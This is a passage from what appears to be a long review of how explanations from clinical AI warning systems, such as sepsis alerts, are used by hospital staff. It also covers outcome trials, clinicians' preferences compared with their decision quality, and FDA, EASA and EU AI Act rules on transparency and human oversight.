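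The card directed people to the patient's image, while the explanations in the intensive care study mainly described the software's calculations. This difference could explain why only the card was associated with more checking of the original evidence, as the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues would suggest. But the X-ray was beside the advice on the same screen, whereas a doctor on a ward would have to walk back to the bed or open another record to check the evidence.

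### Whether hospital staff see the explanation at all

Researchers running a simulation can put the explanation in front of the physician, but hospital staff first have to notice the warning. *Strategies for Embedding Prediction Models in Clinical Decision‑Making Workflows* (2026) describes the usual choice between a pop-up that people have to acknowledge, which gets attention but interrupts their work, and a score on a dashboard, which doesn't interrupt anyone but is easier to miss.

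*When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026) reports that staff at one large American health system acknowledged only 13% of alerts from the widely used Epic Sepsis Model in 2023, and attributes this as much to alert fatigue and workload as to the model's poor performance. These causes are hard to separate because an inaccurate model creates more work. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* (2025) cites an independent test in which only 12% of the model's warnings were correct. Doctors who have dismissed several false warnings in a row have little reason to read the explanation of the next one.

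Staff responded very differently to COMPOSER, a sepsis warning in two emergency departments in San Diego. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024) reports that nurses closed only 5.9% of its alerts without acknowledging them. In more than half of the acknowledgements, nurses chose "Will Notify MD Immediately". The software reduces false alarms by marking a case as indeterminate when the patient is too unlike those it was trained on. Each nurse got fewer than two alerts a month.

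Boussina and colleagues sent the alerts to nurses partly because an emergency physician may have 15 to 20 patients at once and may not open the right record in time. The first person to see the warning may therefore not be the one who orders the antibiotics. If the nurse tells the doctor only that the system flagged sepsis, the doctor never gets the explanation. A reason short enough to repeat over the phone could be more likely to reach the doctor than a chart.

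The nurses' answers also tracked how soon patients got antibiotics. In the study's statistical model, a typical 80-year-old man got them 7.7 hours after arrival if the nurse chose to notify a doctor immediately and 14.5 hours after if she chose "No Infection Suspected". This suggests that nurses meant the answers they clicked. The difference doesn't measure the alert's effect, because nurses probably chose to notify a doctor for patients who already looked infected and would have got antibiotics sooner anyway.

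### Opening the details

Logs of how often staff open the details behind a prediction come closer to measuring the use of explanations. CONCERN, a warning system in four hospitals in the northeastern United States, puts a green, yellow or red icon beside each patient's name. Staff can double-click the icon to see details of the prediction. *Evaluating Equity in Usage and Effectiveness of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (2025) used the logs to check whether staff opened the details more for some groups of patients than for others, and found no significant difference by sex, race, ethnicity or language. The study examined fairness, so it did not test whether patients did better when staff opened the details.

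An older example shows how hard such counts are to interpret. *A validated, real-time prediction model for favorable outcomes in hospitalized COVID-19 patients* (2020) reported that, over three weeks, staff viewed patient lists showing a risk score 1,122 times and opened a fuller report on a single patient 3,374 times. Use of the lists was rising while use of the reports was falling. Staff might have decided that the score alone was enough, but the hospital also had fewer COVID-19 patients by then. The report also contained other information about the patient, so opening it doesn't mean that anyone wanted the score explained.

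None of these hospital studies reports how long staff spent reading an explanation. The closest figures come from a small simulation in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (2025), where two clinicians thought aloud while looking at predictions of whether patients needed hospital care. Both spent an average of 17 seconds on a SHAP explanation and between 20 and just over 30 seconds on two other kinds. Clinicians who know a researcher is listening probably read more carefully than staff on a busy shift, so real reading times could be much shorter.

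The hospital logs also don't record what interrupted people. A nurse who closes an alert after two seconds may have disagreed with it, or a patient may have called for help. To tell these apart, researchers would have to watch staff at work or ask them soon afterwards.

### Did patients do better?

Some warning systems have improved patient outcomes, but none of the studies reviewed here tested how different levels of detail or different modalities affected outcomes in a working hospital system. The studies that measured outcomes compared having a warning with not having one, or responding to a warning with not responding.

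| System | Comparison | Deaths in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| CONCERN | Units that saw the warnings and units that did not | 0.55% and 0.95% |
| COMPOSER | Actual deaths from sepsis and the number expected without the software | 9.5% and 11.4% |
| TREWS | Alerts that staff acted on within three hours and alerts they did not address | 3.3 points lower with a response |

The CONCERN result is the most convincing because the researchers chose at random which hospital units would see the warnings. *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) covered 60,893 hospital stays in 74 units. The software estimates risk from patterns in nurses' notes and measurements, since nurses tend to record more when a patient worries them. After adjustment for differences between patients, the risk of death was 35.6% lower in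 units with the warnings. Patients in those units were also about 25% more likely to have an unplanned transfer to intensive care, perhaps because staff recognised their decline sooner. According to NEJM Journal Watch, the source of the death rates in the table, earlier systems based on vital signs and laboratory results have had mixed success.

CONCERN is good evidence that a warning as brief as a coloured icon can help patients when more detail is a click away. It isn't evidence that the details are unnecessary, because staff who opened them may have acted more sensibly, or may have learned from the first few that they could trust the icon and then stopped opening them.

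The COMPOSER figures need more caution. The death rate among patients with sepsis fell from 10.3% before the software was introduced to 9.5% afterwards, a drop of 0.8 percentage points. The larger reduction of 1.9 points depends on a statistical model, which predicted that the rate would have risen to 11.4% without the software. Only one of the two hospitals had a significant decrease.

TREWS, a sepsis warning system that Johns Hopkins University developed with nurses and intensive care doctors, has the weakest comparison of the three because staff decided which alerts to act on quickly. If they were faster with patients whose sepsis was easy to recognise, those patients might have done better even without the software.

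Many studies of sepsis alerts don't test them in patient care. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) reviewed 11 studies in emergency care, of which only three measured the effects of a working alert on care or outcomes. One of the three was a randomised trial in Thailand, where 68% of patients with sepsis got antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it.

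A trial comparing two explanations would have to be very large to detect a difference in deaths. Suppose a fuller explanation prevented one in ten of the deaths that still occurred in the CONCERN units, lowering the rate from 0.55% to about 0.50%. A simple calculation suggests the trial would need roughly 540,000 hospital stays to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, nearly nine times as many as the CONCERN trial had. Assigning whole units at random, as that trial did, would raise the number further.

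Time to antibiotics would be a more practical outcome, because a much smaller trial could detect a change in it. But researchers would also need to count unnecessary antibiotics among patients without sepsis, which Boussina and colleagues did not do. If a fuller explanation mainly makes staff more willing to follow the software, as several of the experiments with clinicians suggest, it would also speed up treatment for patients who don't need it.

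## What clinicians say they want

Logs and eye trackers can show what staff did with an explanation but rarely why, so researchers have to ask staff what confused them or what they would have liked to see. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 16 studies that did this through interviews or focus groups with hospital staff. All but one had fewer than 25 participants. Only four involved software that a hospital was already using, so most participants had to imagine how a prototype would fit into their work.

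Staff mainly wanted explanations for two purposes. In nine studies they wanted to check whether the software's output made sense, and in eight they wanted information they could act on. They also had clear views about the display:

| Request | Studies |
|---|---|
| Charts simple enough to read at a glance | 6 |
| No complex or multi-page displays | 5 |
| A short summary first, with details on request | 4 |
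| The patient's history and results beside the explanation | 4 |
| Colour to show the level of risk | 3 |
| A choice of format or settings | 3 |
| Factors in order of how much risk they add | 2 |
| Percentages as whole numbers | 2 |

Some of these recommendations rest on comments from very few people. Other staff didn't necessarily disagree, because many interviewers may never have raised the point.

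At least one common request conflicts with the experiments. Participants in two studies didn't want important data in paragraphs, and one said that "tables, grids or graphs, in general, are better". But the neonatal staff in Edinburgh chose better actions when they used text written by colleagues.

In three or four of the studies, participants wanted to see the factors that treatment could change. One pointed out that a doctor can do nothing about a history of hypertension. This request is hard to meet because most of these models predict risk without estimating the effect of treatment, so a long SHAP bar for a treatable factor doesn't mean that treating it will help. Hiding the untreatable factors would also remove part of the reason for the prediction. It would be safer to keep them and state that the chart isn't a list of things to treat.

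### How much detail is enough

Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026), in *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart failure nurses and one internist in Germany. They showed each clinician the same patient's predicted risk of decompensation, a sudden worsening of heart failure, with three explanations. One was a SHAP chart of seven blood values. Another was a table of counterfactuals, which are made-up versions of the patient with different blood values and a lower predicted risk. The third was a rule giving the thresholds for two blood values that put the patient in the high-risk group.

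Twelve of the 15 clinicians ranked the SHAP chart first. Ten commented favourably on its level of detail and five commented critically. Several wanted additions, such as the normal range for each value or its change over time. One cardiologist said that he learned little from a risk of 83%, but that a tenfold increase would make him call the patient immediately.

Ten participants thought the two-value rule was too simple or added nothing they didn't already know. Yet one cardiologist said it would help in a specialty he didn't know well, and another could imagine using it in a letter to a general practitioner. This fits the expertise reversal effect, though the cardiologists were guessing what other readers would need.

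Clinicians can want more than one explanation and still want each one to be short. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) surveyed 39 American nurses and physicians about similar explanations of a patient's risk of deterioration. Thirty wanted to see only the few most important factors, and 18 wanted several types of explanation together. Physicians considered explanations more important after working through five cases, while nurses' opinions didn't change. Brown and colleagues suggest that nurses more often follow set protocols, so knowing the reasons for a prediction is less likely to change what they do.

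*An Explanation User Interface for Artificial Intelligence–Supported Mechanical Ventilation Optimization for Clinicians* (Jung, 2026), a much smaller study, supports the same conclusion. Four physicians and four intensive care nurses, in separate group sessions, tried a prototype for adjusting ventilators. Both groups liked the first layer, which showed the recommendation, the software's certainty and a warning if any input was highly unusual. The second layer listed the inputs and their importance and gave a simplified rule. The physicians found it useful too, but the nurses found it too detailed. With only one group of each, a single persuasive nurse could have produced the difference.

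The content of that first layer is encouraging because users had chosen it in an earlier questionnaire, and because both additions give a hurried reader a reason to doubt the advice without opening anything.

Other clinicians say the need for detail depends on the case. Rahman (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, reports interviews with seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units. Six of the 14 said that explanations mattered more when the patient or the decision was complex. One nurse said that assigning a bed needs little explanation, unlike diagnosing a pneumonia that could be mistaken for chronic lung disease. Rahman also concludes that junior staff need explanations more than senior staff, but only two participants linked this need to experience. The interviews therefore support adjusting explanations to the case more strongly than they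 support adjusting them to seniority.

### What users find ambiguous

Interviews are particularly good at revealing misunderstandings that designers didn't expect. The table combines examples from Haas and colleagues with others from the hospital review:

| What was unclear | What happened | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The axis and units of a SHAP chart | Several cardiovascular staff didn't know what the bars measured | A brief spoken explanation |
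| Blood values without normal ranges | Staff found the chart incomplete | Reference lines |
| Three counterfactuals in a table | Six of 15 people read them as one patient's results over time | A note explaining the layout |
| A probability of 58.6% | The decimal suggested more accuracy than the evidence supported | Whole numbers |
| Negative percentages, or percentages that didn't add up to 100 | Staff were confused | None tested |
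| The abbreviation "PPM" | A user had to guess that it meant a permanent pacemaker | Full names |
| Vital signs beside an X-ray severity score | Physicians thought the score included them | A clear separation |

Only the first repair has been reported to work. The others are requests from users or recommendations from researchers, and some may conflict with each other. For example, if three factors each add 3.4 points, their total is 10.2. A chart rounded to whole numbers would show three bars of 3 points and a total of 10, and a careful reader might wonder why the bars add up to only 9.

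Negative numbers are also hard to avoid, because some inputs lower a prediction. On the surgical patient's chart, "−4 points" beside the white cell count could read "lowers the risk by 4 points". The chart should also include a note that the baseline and the contributions add up to her predicted risk, 68%, so that nobody expects them to add up to 100%.

The counterfactual table caused more dangerous confusion. Some participants saw it as a guide to treatment, while others warned against using it that way. One scenario had a sodium level that a cardiologist called "incompatible with life". The same cardiologist worried that a colleague might give a blood transfusion just because the table showed a lower risk with higher haemoglobin. A note about the layout would not prevent this, because a reader who understands every number can still mistake a calculation for medical advice.

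Designers often misjudge what clinicians will find clear. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar et al., 2025) describes workshops that the UK's medicines regulator organised with clinicians, regulators and data scientists. The data scientists thought their bar charts of influential factors were simple, but the clinicians said they would take too long to interpret. A diagram of every decision path in a model overwhelmed the group. The team then reduced it to one bar per factor, which the clinicians found easier to understand but still too slow for a busy clinic.

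### When explanations disagree

Two explanation methods can give different reasons for the same prediction. Rahman's interviewers showed participants two examples from software that predicts a patient's deterioration up to eight hours ahead. For the first patient, one method listed the vital sign that triggered the hospital's alarm as the main factor, while the other didn't include it among its three factors. For the second patient, both methods included the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

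Rahman reports that participants could tolerate the disagreement as long as the alert was accurate. One senior doctor pointed out that different evidence often leads to the same conclusion. This attitude is sensible when an alert's main purpose is to get someone to examine the patient, because a nurse who arrives for the wrong reason can still notice that the patient is getting worse.

However, the researchers had chosen only correct predictions. On a ward, nobody knows in advance which alerts are correct, and conflicting reasons could be one of the few signs that something is wrong. The interviews can't show whether clinicians would notice that sign or explain it away.

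Three participants warned that ambiguous factors could cause confusion. One doctor said that information out of context would be enough "to make me less certain". Such doubt is a problem if the alert is right but helps if it is wrong. Participants suggested showing trends in vital signs instead of routine facts such as length of stay, and six wanted to know how certain the software was or whether it might be biased. Showing only one method's reasons would make the screen look clearer, but it would hide the disagreement between methods.

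### Preferring an explanation and deciding well

*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* illustrates how far the explanations clinicians prefer can differ from those that help them make good decisions. Five emergency physicians and five infectious disease physicians in Italy looked at predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. Each prediction came with a SHAP chart, a small decision tree and a Bayesian network, which shows how the inputs and the outcome depend on one another.

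Infectious disease physicians preferred the SHAP chart in 72% of cases. Emergency physicians preferred it in 44% and the tree in 36%, and one said the tree resembled the flowcharts that emergency doctors follow in their heads. The difference between the specialties may just reflect which individuals took part. Each specialty had only five physicians, and when two physicians rated the explanations for the same patient, their ratings never reached moderate agreement. The results are therefore weak evidence for giving each specialty its own format.

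The researchers deliberately made half of the predictions wrong, and the physicians knew that some were. The physicians still agreed with 86% of all the predictions, so even if they accepted every correct one, they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. They also rated whether each explanation "helps me take a proper decision", so a high rating on that question does not guarantee that the decision is right.

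This doesn't prove that the explanations misled them. A prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done, and some of those patients may have been borderline cases. The physicians also didn't record a decision before seeing the software's, so they might have made the same mistakes without it.

The question about a proper decision comes from the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, a questionnaire on topics such as understanding, detail, usefulness and trust. Haas and colleagues turned it into open questions. Other studies use the System Usability Scale, which gives a score out of 100, or questions from the Technology Acceptance Model about whether people find a tool useful and easy to use and intend to use it. All of these measure opinions, so a display can score well even if it leads people to accept more mistakes.

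People's opinions about their own understanding can also be misleading. In Brown and colleagues' survey, people who already trusted such software more found its explanations easier to understand. In the German interviews, nine of the 15 participants commented favourably on what they could learn from the SHAP chart about the prediction's accuracy. An implausible bar can be a sign of a mistake, but the chart doesn't show how often the model is right.

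Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician preferences for explainable AI in critical care*, tested understanding directly. They showed 206 clinicians three displays explaining the risk that a patient would soon need a breathing tube, and asked questions that had right answers:

| Display | Preferred by | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heatmap of values and their effects over time | **55%** | 76% |
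| Force plot, which shows factors pushing the risk up or down | 30% | **92%** |
| Bar chart of importance over time | 15% | 90% |

The heatmap was the most popular display, but people also misread it most often. It combined the patient's measurements with their effect on the prediction, which may be more useful once staff have practised with it. But a hospital that chose the heatmap from the preference votes alone would not have known to train its staff.

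It helps to separate clinicians' complaints about explanations from their rankings of them. If a cardiologist says he doesn't know what a SHAP value is, that is strong evidence that a chart of SHAP values needs a label. His saying that he prefers the chart is weaker evidence that he understands it, but it still helps predict whether he will look at it. In one of the reviewed studies, a clinician recalled abandoning a tool because its false alarms created so much work, so even good explanations would have gone unread.

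Preferences are much weaker evidence about decision quality because users don't know which advice is wrong. A doctor can notice that a chart confused her or took too long to read, but she can't report a mistake she missed. She may also prefer reasons that match her own. Twelve of Rahman's 14 participants said that agreement with their own thinking affected their trust, but an explanation that agrees with a doctor's mistake is the least likely to correct it.

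Other studies have found the same gap. The doctors and students who judged chest X-rays rated text explanations highest, although these made them accept more wrong advice. Nagendran and Festor found that physicians' own reports were a poor guide to how they used AI. Gambetti and colleagues describe a study by Gombolay and colleagues (2024) in which clinicians who found neurology software more explainable tended to perform worse.

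### Small samples and why they are still useful

Gambetti and colleagues surveyed 31 evaluations of medical explanations and found a median of about 16 participants, with a range from 3 to 116. Only nine studies had at least 30. Sixteen used questionnaires, five had participants think aloud, four used interviews, one used a focus group, and five combined methods.

Clinicians' overall opinion was positive in 20 of the studies, neutral in 11 and negative in none. Clinicians may welcome explanations that much, but people who volunteer for such studies are often interested in AI, and participants may be polite to researchers who built the tool. In the German study, one of the two interviewers had helped develop the prototype. Researchers may also be less likely to publish a study of a display that everybody disliked.

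With only 15 German participants, the share of all such staff who would rank the SHAP chart first could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 96%, even if the participants were a random sample. They were a convenience sample recruited through professional networks, so the uncertainty is greater.

But a small study can be very good at finding problems. If one clinician in ten would misread a label, the chance that at least one of 16 participants misreads it is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. The designer can then rewrite the label without knowing exactly how common the mistake is. With four participants the chance is only 34%, so a team that tests a display with four nurses should repeat the test after each redesign.

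This is a strong reason to consult users early, when changes are easier to make. Gambetti and colleagues counted only 12 studies in which researchers asked clinicians for feedback before developing the software. Clinicians can also say which decision an explanation is for, who will read it and what information the reader already has on another screen. Experiments rarely supply these details because researchers settle them before the experiment starts.

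The same sessions could also test clinicians' decisions. Researchers could ask clinicians to record their own judgement, then show them advice that is sometimes clearly wrong, and finally ask which display they prefer. A dozen participants would be too few to compare error rates precisely, but if eight of them accepted a dangerous dose while praising the explanation, the researchers would know not to rely on the praise.

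## What regulators require of explanations in medicine and aviation

Even when clinicians understand an explanation, the developer still has to satisfy regulators. In the United States, a good enough explanation can help exempt medical software from regulation as a device, but not if the software supports urgent decisions. European aviation guidance comes closest to asking for tailored explanations. The EU's AI Act of 2024 will legally require developers and hospitals to inform the users of many medical systems and keep people in charge of those systems.

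### How an explanation can exempt software in the United States

Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, decision-support software is not a medical device if it meets four conditions. It must not analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart trace. It must work from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines. It must support health professionals, so software that advises patients doesn't qualify. And it must let the professional "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

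Those conditions are law. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is non-binding guidance on how the agency interprets them, so developers may meet them in other ways. For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of who the software is for, which inputs it uses, and how its developers built and tested it. The software should also flag missing, corrupted or unexpected data for each patient. The FDA also recommends presenting the information most relevant to the decision first, with more detail available as appropriate, which amounts to a layered explanation.

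The lower layers of an explanation have to contain a lot of detail. In one of the FDA's examples, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram, and its developer discloses that the training data covered 100,000 cases from ten sites. The software still fails the fourth condition because the doctor can't see which inputs it used, how varied the cases were or which variables influenced the recommendation. In another example, software that produces a ranked list of depression treatments fails partly because the doctor can't open the full reports of the studies behind the list.

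The legal test is what the developer intends the software to make possible. Developers don't have to prove that doctors read the reasons or use them to catch mistakes, although the FDA notes that some developers may need to run usability tests. This safeguard is weak if doctors behave like the students who chose between uncrewed vehicles. Seeing the software's calculations barely improved those students' ability to reject wrong advice.

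### Why urgent software can't qualify

The FDA does not accept that software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" can meet the fourth condition, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the reasons for its output. Such software remains a device however good its explanations are, and its developer has to follow the rules for devices. These can include getting authorisation before selling it, as the developers of the ImmunoScore did.

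The FDA does not define "time-critical" in minutes or hours, but its examples show roughly what the limit is. It does not intend to enforce the device rules against a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart problems from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It would regulate the same program if it predicted the risk for the next 24 hours. "Time-critical" therefore includes decisions for which a doctor could easily spare half a minute to read a chart.

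The FDA recently changed where it considers urgency. Under its 2022 guidance, summarised in JD Supra's *FDA Finalizes Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance*, software for time-critical decisions also failed the third condition, on supporting professionals. The FDA dropped that interpretation on 6 January 2026 and deleted some leftover wording on 29 January. JD Supra's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* concludes that the revision lets software do more without counting as a device.

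Little has changed for urgent software, though, because it still fails the fourth condition. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's commentary, also finds no fundamental shift toward deregulation. The revision matters more for software that gives a single recommendation, because the FDA now intends not to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

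The FDA justifies its treatment of urgency by arguing that automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on automated suggestions, increases when people have too little time to consider other information. The only study it cites, for this or anything else in the guidance, is a 2004 aerospace conference paper by M. L. Cummings. The claim is plausible, since people who saw the advice from the start in the larger alien-puzzle experiment overrelied on it more under time pressure. The agency cites no experiment for its advice on what an explanation should contain or how to avoid information overload. It also revised the guidance without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, call unusual for changes of this size. Researchers can submit newer evidence at any time, but the FDA may not act on it until it next revises the guidance.

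### Transparency principles for machine learning

The FDA's advice on the fourth condition is for software meant to fall outside device regulation, so it offers little help to developers of urgent alerts. The agency's principles for devices that use machine learning are more relevant. It published them with the Canadian and British regulators in June 2024 (Tazbaz, 2024, *CDRH Issues Guiding Principles for Transparency of Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices*).

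The FDA's *Transparency for Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices* recommends a level of detail that suits the audience, which may mean plain language for some readers and technical language for specialists. It recommends ordering the content by importance or in the way that best supports decisions. It also suggests that software can personalise and adapt its information, and lists audio, video, text, alerts and diagrams as possible forms. A warning could appear only at a high-risk step or when the input has some unusual feature.

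They also recommend giving the reasons for an output when these are "available and easily understood". A developer whose model is hard to explain could read that as permission to leave the reasons out. The principles are voluntary, and the regulators cite no experiments to support them. They also give no guidance on how many factors a user needs, such as whether to show a nurse two or five.

### Fitting explanations to pilots and controllers

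The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) goes into more detail in the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people such as pilots, air traffic controllers and maintenance engineers. EASA describes its objectives as a first set and not yet "definitive or detailed guidance", so they are not binding on their own.

EASA says developers should match an explanation's level of detail, which it calls the "level of abstraction", to the task, the situation, and the user's expertise and general trust in the system. If an assistant recommends diverting a flight to another airport, for example, a new pilot might need to see how it weighed fuel, weather and runway length, while an experienced captain might need only the deciding factor. EASA wants explanations to be concise when time is critical, but they can be richer when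 workload is low.

These rules can conflict for a new pilot in an emergency, as Fernando and colleagues' rules did for a junior doctor at her first cardiac arrest. EASA calls for a trade-off between detail and mental effort but gives no method for calculating it.

EASA's advice on trust is riskier. It suggests that people who trust the system may accept less detail, while people with low trust may ask for more. If developers follow that pattern, the users most likely to accept a mistake will have the least information to help them notice it. Srinivasan and Thomason instead gave users reasons to doubt the AI's advice when their trust was high, which reduced inappropriate reliance.

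EASA has separate objectives for the timing of explanations. An assistant should tell the crew before it lowers the landing gear, because the change affects how the aircraft flies. Other explanations can come during the action, afterwards or on request. EASA states in one place that users in time-critical situations need concise explanations, and in another that they would get no benefit from an explanation in real time. Both could be right if users have minutes in the first case and seconds in the second, but EASA doesn't make this distinction.

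EASA also counts training as part of the explanation. A pilot who has learned how the system works can often infer the reason for its advice without reading anything. Hospitals could likewise teach staff to read a SHAP chart before they need one in an emergency.

The concept paper describes three ways to adjust detail. The designer can set a default, users can choose a setting in advance, or the system can adapt to the situation within limits the designer has fixed. Where a system allows customisation, users should be able to change the level of detail. They should also be able to ask for more when they need it. EASA cites no studies for these objectives. The students opened the full display in only about 40% of missions, which is a reason not to rely on requests alone.

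EASA is now turning this work into rules. It published a first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, with consultation due to close in February 2026, according to Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework*. The proposal contains general specifications for trustworthy AI. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply them to particular areas of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a proposed third issue of the concept paper and took comments until 12 August. When EASA (2026) described its recent AI work to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September, it listed neither a second proposal nor an adopted rule.

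### Information, oversight and explanation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, but its duties on explanation apply mainly to systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because it is a regulated product, or part of one, that needs an outside safety assessment, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because the Act's Annex III lists its use, such as emergency healthcare triage. The Act's requirements apply to aircraft through aviation's own rules instead, which is why EASA is writing its proposals.

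Article 13 requires the developer to make the system transparent enough that the organisation using it can interpret its output and use that output appropriately. The instructions must cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where applicable, its ability to explain its output.

Under Article 14, the system's design must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stay aware of automation bias, and ignore or override its advice. Under Article 26, a hospital must assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

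Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a system listed in Annex III significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. If asked, the organisation that made the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the listed uses and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates in May 2026:

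| Duty | Who owes it | Medical devices | Listed uses, such as emergency triage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information for users | Developer | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Human oversight | Developer and hospital | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |
| Explanation of a decision | Hospital | No such right unless the use is also listed | 2 August 2026 on paper |

Article 86 is outside the chapter that the negotiators agreed to delay, so its starting date appears not to have moved. But the right it grants applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules for deciding which systems are high-risk are in the delayed chapter. A patient would therefore probably struggle to use the right before December 2027.

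### A sepsis or stroke alert under the medical rules

Suppose the developer of the software that flagged the surgical patient wants to sell it in both places. In the United States, the FDA's examples of devices include software that detects a life-threatening condition "such as stroke or sepsis" and raises an alarm. Such software fails the third condition because it gives a specific diagnostic output, and the fourth because the decision is time-critical. It would still be a device if the developer added a SHAP chart, a text explanation and a list of similar cases.

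Software that works only from a radiologist's written findings, without analyzing the brain scan itself, is still a device under the FDA's guidance if it indicates whether to start a particular drug for a suspected stroke. By contrast, software that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt, provided the doctor can review its reasons.

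In the EU, the sepsis alert would normally need an outside assessment as a medical device, so it would count as high-risk. From August 2028, its developer would have to supply the instructions and design the alert for human oversight, and the hospital would have to assign trained staff. None of these duties requires the alert to show a particular chart or number of factors.

The patient's right to an explanation would depend on where the hospital used the software, so two patients could have different rights after the same software made the same mistake. An alert that ranks people waiting in an emergency department may well count as triage, but an alert on a surgical ward probably doesn't.

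### Informing people without slowing them down

Under Article 13, the instructions must be both "concise" and "complete". A developer can usually meet both requirements because staff can read the instructions during training. At 240 words a minute, reading 500 words of instructions once takes about two minutes, but reading them with each of 40 alerts would take almost an hour and a half. Reading a 20-word caution on each alert would take a little over three minutes in total.

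The patient's right under Article 86 causes even less delay, because the hospital explains the decision afterwards. But a hospital that tailors its explanations would need to know which version the doctor saw. EASA asks developers to record enough data to explain a system's behaviour and its interactions with the user after the event, and hospital software could record similar data.

The conflict is over information that a doctor needs when deciding, such as a warning that a test result is missing, because it has to be on the first screen rather than in the manual. A general reminder about automation bias is less worth including there, because it would be the same on every alert and staff could soon stop noticing it.

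Some warnings are necessary only because the display is confusing. Users of the ImmunoScore have to know that a score of 20 does not mean a 20% chance of sepsis. The developer could repeat this warning on every screen. If testing supported it, the developer could instead show an actual probability, which would make the warning unnecessary.
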